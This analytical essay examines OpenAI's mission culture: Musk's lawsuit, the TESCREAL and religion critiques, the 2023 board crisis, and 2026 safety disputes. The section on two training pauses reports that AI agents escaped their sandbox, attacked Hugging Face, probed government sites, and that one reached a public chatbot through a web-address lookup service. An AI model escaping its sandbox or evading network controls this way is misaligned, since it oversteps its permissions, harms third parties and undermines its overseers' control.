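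Musk told the others that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the figure of $10 billion. He was probably right. Microsoft and other backers were unwilling to donate billions and wanted a financial return (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI therefore created a business that could offer them a share of future profits. No founder seems to have had a realistic plan for raising that much as a charity, including Musk, who wanted to rely on Tesla.

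The need was less urgent in 2017 than this account suggests. Brockman wrote in November that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money wouldn't make it move faster then. Still, $150 million was almost three times the total it appears to have raised from donors.

OpenAI needed $10 billion only because it wanted to build AGI itself. A nonprofit that studied other companies' models or campaigned for regulation could have managed on much less. The expense of racing doesn't excuse seeking profits if OpenAI's entry into the race did more harm than good, so the defence works only for someone who already accepts the argument for building AGI first.

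A further objection is that this reasoning can justify almost any profitable step. More money buys more computing power, which improves OpenAI's chance of building AGI first, and OpenAI believes that would be good for humanity. The same reasoning would support raising prices, selling advertisements or giving investors better terms. OpenAI put some limit on the pursuit of profit in 2019 by capping its investors' returns, but it dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, when it again needed more capital.

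The founders turned down some money. They refused Musk's terms and refused to join Tesla, although Musk was their largest donor and Tesla could have paid for hardware. But in both cases, accepting would have meant giving up control of OpenAI, so a desire for power would have led to the same choice.

The founders also considered raising $10 billion by selling a cryptocurrency. OpenAI says that Musk agreed to this in mid-January 2018 but changed his mind by the end of the month, when the others no longer favored it either. The safety team had concerns, and Musk objected that the sale would destroy OpenAI's credibility. This is a better example of the founders giving up a profitable idea, but losing credibility would also have hurt the business.

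The need for capital also doesn't explain why the founders should own so much. Investors wanted a return, and researchers with offers from Google wanted shares, so OpenAI had to give shares to both. Brockman was not an outside investor, and by his own account he didn't work mainly for the money. If Altman could run the company without equity, Brockman could presumably have helped run it with much less than 3.5%.

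### What the jury decided

In January 2026 the judge allowed several of Musk's claims to go to trial, including fraud, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). A professor of nonprofit law told Fortune that donors who dislike how a charity spends their money can usually only stop giving. The exception is fraud, for which a donor must prove that someone lied to him when he made the gift.

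Musk originally brought 26 claims. Shortly before the trial, the judge granted his request to reduce the case to two, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury therefore did not have to consider fraud, the claim that depended most directly on what Altman and Brockman intended when they accepted his money.

To win his charitable trust claim, Musk needed to show that his gifts came with conditions. He said OpenAI had to be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge found the evidence on this unclear but good enough for a trial, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyers said the donations were unconditional. Musk's own emails complicated his claim, because he had accepted in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open and had negotiated in 2017 to turn it into a company.

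On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. Their finding was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jurors answered only questions about the time limit on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly.

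Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019, and he sued in 2024, the year after he founded xAI. The delay is some evidence that the nonprofit wasn't his main concern, since a donor who cared mostly about it would probably have objected sooner. But OpenAI's business was worth much less before ChatGPT, so the change may have seemed less serious in 2019.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No ruling on an appeal appears to have been published by early December 2026. An appeal would mainly concern whether he sued in time, so if he won, a court would probably still have to hear the rest of the case.

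## Is the mission culture an ideology or a religion?

The trial of Musk's lawsuit dealt with what a few men intended. Several outside writers think those intentions matter less than beliefs the founders shared with many other people in and around Silicon Valley. Some trace the origins of these beliefs, while others study the community that spreads them or compare them to a religious faith.

### The TESCREAL thesis

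In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. They named seven and combined the initials into an acronym, TESCREAL. They explain it in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public discussion:

- Transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically
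- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s
- Singularitarianism, which puts special weight on an intelligence explosion
- Cosmism, which looks forward to colonising space and re-engineering the universe
- Rationalism, the effort to reason better that grew up around LessWrong
- Effective altruism
- Longtermism, the view that the value of what people do now depends almost entirely on its effects in the far future

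Torres, a former longtermist, thinks longtermism explains the obsession with AGI. One estimate puts the number of people who could live in the future at 10⁵⁸, while about 1.3 billion people live in poverty today. If everyone counts equally, even a tiny increase in the odds of that future outweighs anything one could do for the poor. AGI might either bring that future about or prevent it.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of a paper by Gebru and Torres, the two drew on leading figures' writings, reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the seven movements have a common ancestry and overlapping members, expect either utopia or apocalypse, share discriminatory attitudes and a fixation on IQ, and have received tens of billions of dollars from sympathetic billionaires.

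The common ancestor is eugenics. Its first wave, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to improve populations by influencing who had children. Some eugenicists wanted to go further and create a superior species, and this idea became transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was a leader of the British Eugenics Society. A second wave came with genetic engineering, which promised to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres see AGI as the next step, in which engineers build the superior being instead of breeding it.

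The link between these movements and the AI labs is well documented. According to MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* (2025), Shane Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, a leading cosmist, for the title of a 2007 book, and later took the term to DeepMind. The article also quotes a 2023 post in which Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI".

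The link to eugenics is a much weaker explanation for why anyone builds AGI, because the idea has other origins. In a 1951 radio broadcast, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the dominance of the machine", according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Both men, like Good in 1965, were reasoning about what machines might do. The reasons OpenAI's founders gave one another concerned Google, safety and control, and none depends on a belief about heredity.

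Even a direct line of descent wouldn't show that the belief is false. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers of every political view now use. A disreputable origin is a reason to check whether an old mistake has survived, such as treating intelligence as a single quantity that some people have more of. But the build-first argument doesn't require that assumption, only machines that can do the work.

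### Creed or common assumptions?

Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views, but they claim the ideologies drive the race anyway, which could be true if the founders and donors held them. Peter Thiel, an early backer of both DeepMind and OpenAI, went further at a dinner in late 2023. He reportedly told Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company", and Altman tried not to roll his eyes. Hilton's estimate that only a minority had joined mainly to reduce existential risk suggests Thiel was exaggerating.

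In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the most detailed reply to the thesis, Brennan distinguishes what people believe from the assumptions behind their arguments. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. But both assume that AI is one of the most important technologies in history and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but both take elections for granted.

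If that is right, the acronym helps outsiders understand why people in Silicon Valley argue about AGI so much. It is much less useful for predicting what any of them will do, because it covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to ban it.

Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, which is enough to deserve attention without counting future people. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected number is eight, and only a longtermist would make it a priority. Brennan says that hardly anyone worried about AI puts the chance that low. Gebru does remember hearing the argument from tiny probabilities from someone who had been to an effective altruism conference, but Altman's case for OpenAI did not rely on tiny probabilities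 or 10⁵⁸ future people.

### How a community makes knowledge

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, and four colleagues studied how people concerned with AI safety became an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

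Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues began their study of the AI safety community in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to causes such as AI safety before his exchange collapsed. Ahmed described their findings in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Recruits came mostly from computer science, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and they read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others built on it quickly. The community had its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations, which gave journalists and officials figures on how many people fear AI.

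Ahmed added in a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that donors pay for journalism fellowships in major newsrooms. By Ahmed's count, about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the safety field, which could lead readers to mistake a minority view for a consensus.

This research explains how a small group could gain so much influence, whether or not the group is right. It also identifies a real danger, because ten researchers who agree after reading the same book and posting on the same forum provide much less evidence than ten who reached the conclusion separately. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses this risk of "monoculture" and proposes a code that would require researchers to publish enough for outsiders to check their claims.

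The study has limits as an account of the labs. It started with one donor's grants, so it was likely to find well-connected people and miss others. Most academic fields also have favourite books, donors and prizes. Ahmed grants something close to this, saying that the community uses institutions "the way they have been designed to be used". The study is also about AI safety, which occupied about a tenth of OpenAI's staff in 2022.

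There is some evidence that the community listens to criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, included a question about big mistakes the community had made. Ahmed's own paper got a weaker response. A LessWrong member posted the abstract and introduction because other members might find them interesting, and the three comments that followed were about how hard the text was to read.

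### Hao's empire

In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour and justified it by promising to save souls. She thinks the promise that AGI will benefit all humanity serves the same purpose for companies that take people's data, work and resources. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, a TechCrunch interview, she recalls people at OpenAI and elsewhere "whose voices were shaking from the fervor of their beliefs in AGI". Michigan Public (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV has also warned that AI could become a new colonialism.

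Hao quotes from *Successful people*, a blog post Altman published in 2013, more than two years before OpenAI began. In it, Altman repeats a saying he had heard from the technology executive Qi Lu, that the most successful people create religions. Altman adds that the best founders want to start "something closer to a religion" and only later find that a company is the easiest way to do it.

According to Calfkicker's *Before OpenAI, Sam Altman Argued the Most Powerful Companies Function Like Religions*, Hao thinks Altman applied this idea to OpenAI, choosing a mission that would attract talent and public goodwill because he couldn't outspend Google. The founders' recruiting emails from 2015 show them using the mission this way. But Altman's blog post is about start-ups in general, and the observation was common among investors. In a16z's *On a Mission*, an investor says that companies with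 a stronger ideology seem to do better, largely because the best people don't want to work only for money. Altman could have noticed this and still picked a mission he believed in. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao says she finds it hard to tell whether he is a believer.

Some critics doubt that the fear is real. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, reports that some people called Jacob Coxon's warning a publicity stunt when Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. But Coxon had said that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. The emails of 2015 to 2018 support this claim, because the founders wrote to one another about catastrophe when they had no product to advertise.

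This doesn't refute Hao's thesis, because sincere beliefs can also be used to justify a land grab, and many missionaries were sincere. Her argument is weaker when she says "a tiny possibility on the far-off horizon" can't excuse the damage AI is doing now. She supports this with a survey from early 2025, in which about 75% of long-standing researchers outside industry thought the field wasn't on a path to AGI. If the possibility isn't tiny, she needs another reason, such as that the people being harmed never agreed to it.

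### Five ways to resemble a religion

In *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, Shullenberger (August 2026) wrote of "prophecies, heresies and false messiahs". In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (September 2026) described "cult-like beliefs" that people in mainstream discussion now treat as settled. Such comparisons are easy to make and hard to refute because almost any committed group resembles a religion in some way, so they are more useful when broken into parts.

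Belief in AGI resembles prophecy in form. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council cites a historian's definition of millennialism as belief in a coming transformation of society that will change everything. AGI believers fit that definition, but so would someone in 1780 who expected steam engines to transform the world. A forecast differs from a prophecy because it can fail. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and nobody did. Shane Legg gave probabilities for three years, which anyone can compare with what happens.

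Moral urgency is the feature of an ideology or religion that best fits the mission culture. The podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describes a community that keeps reproducing its own urgency, partly through fear that China will build AGI first. OpenAI's founders did this too when they cited China, as well as Google, as a reason to hurry. But climate campaigners and wartime governments also feel urgency, sometimes with good reason.

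The idea of religious initiation fits the AI safety community better than the labs. A newcomer to AI safety may go through a student group, a reading list and a forum before getting a job, though applicants to Anthropic must also pass a culture interview. At OpenAI, chants of "feel the AGI" sound like ritual, but staff treated their yearly vote on AGI's arrival as a bit of fun. OpenAI also hired people such as Catherine Olsson, who came partly for prestige and pay, so if its culture resembled a religion, it was not a very strict one.

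The most serious charge is that believers resist counter-evidence. In the MIT Technology Review article, Will Douglas Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, though he says it isn't exactly one. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in summer 2025, he writes, believers postponed their predicted dates for AGI instead of doubting that it was coming. He also describes research by Jeremy Cohen on a group in Arizona whose members thought they were immortal. When some of them died, the others decided each death was a kind of suicide.

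Moving a predicted date back is often the right response when time passes without AGI. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive within ten years and thinks each year equally likely, which gives a 50% chance that it arrives within five. If the first year passes without it, nine equally likely years remain, so the 50% point is now four and a half years away, half a year later than the original date. Moving the date this way isn't dogmatic, but it would be dogmatic to remain certain that AGI was coming once all ten years had passed without it.

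Some believers have also changed their minds about more than dates. Yudkowsky gave up his plan to build a superhuman AI and now wants to stop everyone else from building one. People Cohen studied in Arizona could explain away any death, but AGI believers would find it very hard to explain away a decade of stalled progress despite far more computing power.

Believers in AGI can avoid being proved wrong because the term is so vague. A senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. If it were further off, the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street, and if it were almost here, there would be no point in joining. This describes an unfalsifiable belief well, though the executive evidently didn't share it.

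The splits between AI labs resemble religious schisms only on the surface. Shullenberger compares Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to "splinter sects", but Amodei's complaints about Altman were mostly about honesty and control, and both men went on building AGI for much the same stated reasons. Silicon Valley companies have also split without any religious disagreement. In 1957 eight engineers left William Shockley's laboratory to found Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of them later left to found Intel. Gebru's explanation of Musk's behavior isn't religious either. She thinks he warns of an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading company, and then starts his own.

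### What progress has and hasn't settled

Heaven called a machine that is smarter than people and can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". Legg told him that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe". By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The people on the fringe had been right, when most experts were wrong, that general-purpose systems would come to do difficult intellectual work. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Heaven that the real article of faith was the belief that AGI wouldn't happen, an argument that is much stronger now than when he made it.

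Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, rejects that claim and calls AGI a marketing term. A model can excel at mathematics and programming and still not meet the Charter's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, so one can accept the progress and doubt the announcement. But sceptics should say in advance what would count as AGI, or their position can't be proved wrong either.

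Progress in AI supports the first premise of the build-first argument, that AGI is possible and fairly near. It provides little evidence for the last premise, that the people building AGI are more trustworthy than their rivals. It also doesn't show that the result will be either paradise or extinction.

Several of the critics' arguments are therefore unaffected. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can properly test a system with a defined purpose, but not one meant to do everything. Labs can test for particular dangers, but only those someone has thought of. Gebru also points to a harm that would be just as great if AGI were certain to come. Kenyan workers filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT, and one said that five months of this work had damaged his mental state and that he had lost his family as a result.

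Tina Law, who studies technology policy at the University of California, Davis, told Heaven that when companies call something inevitable, people doubt whether they can resist it. OpenAI's founders began with that claim, which suited them because people see no need to ask permission for something they think will happen anyway. Hao's complaint that a few companies are making decisions for everyone becomes more serious if the believers are right about AGI, because a small group with mistaken ideas could then end up with the power that Brockman and Sutskever did not want to give Musk, rather than just wasting a lot of money.

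## Did the mission restrain the labs when it was tested?

The mission can restrain a company only if people act on it when they have something to lose by it. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have gone through several disputes in which the mission, or someone's reading of it, conflicted with money, speed or loyalty. A few of these disputes changed what the company did, and others ended with people leaving.

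### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors, Sutskever and three people from outside the company, voted to dismiss him. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. The nonprofit board was meant to keep any one person from controlling AGI.

The board relied heavily on the memos Sutskever had compiled. The allegations, as Tech Brew summarises them, were that Altman had misrepresented facts and deceived the board about safety protocols. But the board kept the memos secret and gave the staff no examples, so employees had to decide whether to believe the accusation over a leader they knew.

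Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By 20 November OpenAI had had three chief executives in three days, as Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI's meltdown*. More than 730 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back, according to Allwork.Space (2023). That was roughly 95% of the company's staff of about 770. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and Sutskever and two of the outside directors lost their board seats.

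One of those two, Helen Toner, later said that a company lawyer had tried an "intimidation" tactic on her, according to Fortune's *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023). The lawyer had argued that directors who let OpenAI fall apart would breach their legal duties.

In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Read literally, the Charter supports the directors, because it puts humanity before the company and commits OpenAI to stop competing if a careful rival gets close enough to AGI. But the directors had no such rival ready to take over. Reuters reported at the time that they had asked Amodei about replacing Altman and merging Anthropic with OpenAI, and that he had declined.

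In 2023 OpenAI's staff kept Sam Altman in charge by threatening to leave together, and their threat proved stronger than the board's legal authority. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had expected the threat of leaving to lose its force once OpenAI was on track to AGI.

### The mission, Altman or the shares?

The employees accused the directors of lacking care for the mission, and someone who thought OpenAI was more careful than its competitors had a good reason to save it. But the threat to move to Microsoft is hard to reconcile with a wish to protect the mission. Microsoft had no Charter and no nonprofit in control, and it would have gained most of the people who knew how to build OpenAI's models.

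Loyalty to Altman is a better explanation. Chelsea Voss, for example, vouched for him in a post that week, and the directors had given employees little evidence to weigh against their own experience of him.

Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. At that price, a ten-thousandth of the company was worth about $8.6 million. A collapse would have ended the sale.

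Nearly everyone signed, so we can't tell from the list which motive mattered most. At most about 40 people didn't sign. If a tenth of the staff still worked on alignment, as Hilton had estimated for 2022, that was about 77 people, and at least 37 of them must have signed even if all the non-signers worked on alignment. Signing was a risk for the first hundred people, but it became easier as the list grew, and by the last hundred it was risky to refuse, especially for those who expected Altman to return.

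Sutskever's signature shows that people could sign without trusting Altman. He had argued for the dismissal and presumably decided that a ruined OpenAI would be worse than Altman's return. Other employees may have reasoned the same way. We don't know whether they would have signed if they had read the memos, or if they had already sold their shares.

OpenAI announced in March 2024 that a law firm had found nothing in Altman's conduct that required his removal. Tech Brew notes that the investigation produced no written report, so the staff still couldn't check whether they had backed the right side. Hetzner (2023) reported in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that some had begun to reconsider OpenAI's future as soon as the crisis ended, and that experts were warning of a brain drain.

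### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to Sutskever and Leike's new superintelligence alignment ("superalignment") team. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker found that the team got only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

The promise applied over four years to the computers OpenAI had already secured, so a slow start wouldn't necessarily have broken it. But OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after only ten months, when both its leaders had resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which supports The New Yorker's figures. OpenAI couldn't use the team's chips to train or run products, so the promise directly tested how much the company would give up for safety.

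Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, also left and suggested that the company was creating divisions among its staff, Fortune reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*. He also described a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and thought rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

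The resignations may have had some effect, though they didn't get the team its computers. Less than two weeks after Leike left, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors. VentureBeat saw this as an attempt to address the concerns on the company's own terms. At first the committee could only make recommendations. In September 2024 OpenAI gave it the authority to delay a release, but not to decide how many chips safety researchers got. The power to delay a release is close to the "second key" Altman had described to Musk in 2015.

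### The exit agreements and the June letter

When Kokotajlo resigned, OpenAI asked him to sign the agreement not to criticise the company. He refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Vox published the terms of these agreements in May 2024. Within days OpenAI said it would not take vested equity from anyone, and it released most former employees from their promises.

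OpenAI conceded quickly and completely. The agreements threatened the savings of everyone who might leave, so an engineer with no interest in existential risk had as much reason to object as a safety researcher did. OpenAI also gave up no chips or time by dropping them. Kokotajlo's refusal is still some of the best evidence of sincerity in OpenAI's history, because he was ready to give up most of what he owned for the right to speak.

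On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

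Burga (2024), in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, covered the letter as an accusation that the companies were concealing risks. Platformer complained that the signatories had accused OpenAI of recklessness but given few details. The lack of detail made their warning hard to assess, though the confidentiality agreements they were protesting could explain it. Hilton and Daniel Ziegler, by then former employees, signed by name. All four signatories still working at OpenAI signed anonymously, so they evidently didn't trust the company to welcome criticism. In response, OpenAI announced no concession as clear as dropping the exit agreements.

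In April 2025 former employees and independent experts also appealed to officials with legal power, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports. The following month, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. The former employees can claim some of the credit for that decision, but the attorneys general could have gone to court without them.

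### Brockman's second $25 million

Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. A super PAC is a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts but can't give directly to candidates. Leading the Future said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Brockman called the gift personal, but OpenAI employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

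OpenAI employees also gave money, in opposition to Brockman, their president. Brockman opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who defended the right of states to regulate AI safety. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that supported him. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 of their own money for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. That was less than a hundredth of Brockman's first gift.

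*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a blog post about the company's political views. OpenAI said in the post that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the fund had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

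The pressure probably mattered, because Brockman said its effect on the staff was what troubled him. But the second donation had been due by the end of March and hadn't arrived, so he may have had doubts for months. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but as a rival fund it would naturally want to claim a victory.

The concession was also small. Brockman saved $25 million, less than a thousandth of his stake in OpenAI. Leading the Future kept his first gift and had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The employees had persuaded Brockman to stop funding a campaign against regulation, but they hadn't changed how OpenAI trained or released anything.

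### Two pauses in training

The mission was tested again in the summer of 2026, with more at stake. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing had escaped from their sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and were attacking Hugging Face. Thousands of agents had escaped, and hundreds took part in the attack.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. It had also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out the most serious kinds of cyberattack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the extra security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's largest planned training run was still on hold while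 it collected more evidence of alignment. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading lab had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking abilities.

OpenAI released Astra in early September. On 15 September, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said the company shouldn't train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people could monitor and control the model. Five days later another agent escaped. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a service it could use to look up web addresses.

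OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It admitted that its AI agents' escape had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

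These were real sacrifices, but a company with no mission would also have had reasons to make them. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers and interfered with government websites, and lawmakers were demanding that AI companies slow down. The case that the mission restrained OpenAI is stronger in September, when the escape that led to the pause had apparently done little harm by itself. Even then, OpenAI had been disclosing other incidents for weeks, and one more serious attack could have led a government to impose a much longer pause.

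The incident did get safety work more computing power. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That is a large and continuing expense, though not the same as the fifth of all its computers that OpenAI had promised the superalignment team. OpenAI by then had an actual attack to explain, while Leike's team had asked for resources to prevent a future danger.

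Three days before the second pause ended, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working towards full safety cases, so the evidence it required before restarting was probably weaker than the standard Altman had set in the interview. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools.

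Some of OpenAI's leaders had publicly supported being able to slow down. In 2026, employees of the leading labs signed an open letter asking for the means to pace AI development. The signatories included Pachocki, Zaremba and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI responded that the world would need to control the pace "at some point in the future". This response didn't commit anyone to slowing down on a particular date, but managers who already supported being able to slow down may have found it easier to approve a pause.

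### Three dismissals

On 1 October, the day the second pause ended, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. A week later they published a four-page letter disputing this and warning that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

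They gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack. He said the company told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

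Balesni thought OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three denied leaking concerns to The Information about the monitoring of Astra.

OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, but employers often have legal reasons not to discuss individual dismissals, so this doesn't show that it has no case. Some of the dispute should be easy to settle. If Wang asked the IT department to end her access, for example, there is probably a record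 of the request.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or give outside auditors much less access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations whose staff would become "embedded assessors". OpenAI therefore kept working with METR, but the access was narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September.

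In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups assessing OpenAI seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack. Assessors from one group, Apollo Research, can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

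That restriction matters more after the dismissals. Employees who saw Korbak lose his job may hesitate to talk to METR's staff, whatever the real reason he was dismissed, and the approval rule lets OpenAI know who wants to talk to them.

### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention than most. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote in a post, "Neither company is acting responsibly." The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

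*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. It is to Anthropic's credit that a senior employee could say this. But if the head of the research thinks there is no plan, one would expect the company to slow down until it has one. Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November, but nothing published connects the delay to Coxon, and the company had had several incidents of its own by then.

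David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's public safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). The September pause supports the claim about slowing down, but it doesn't address his complaint about the culture, which his work on the reports put him in a good position to judge.

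Bengio's appeal to safety-minded staff to leave came in the same weeks. No mass departure had followed by early December.

### When staff changed a decision

| Dispute | What staff did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | About 95% threatened to leave together | The board reinstated him |
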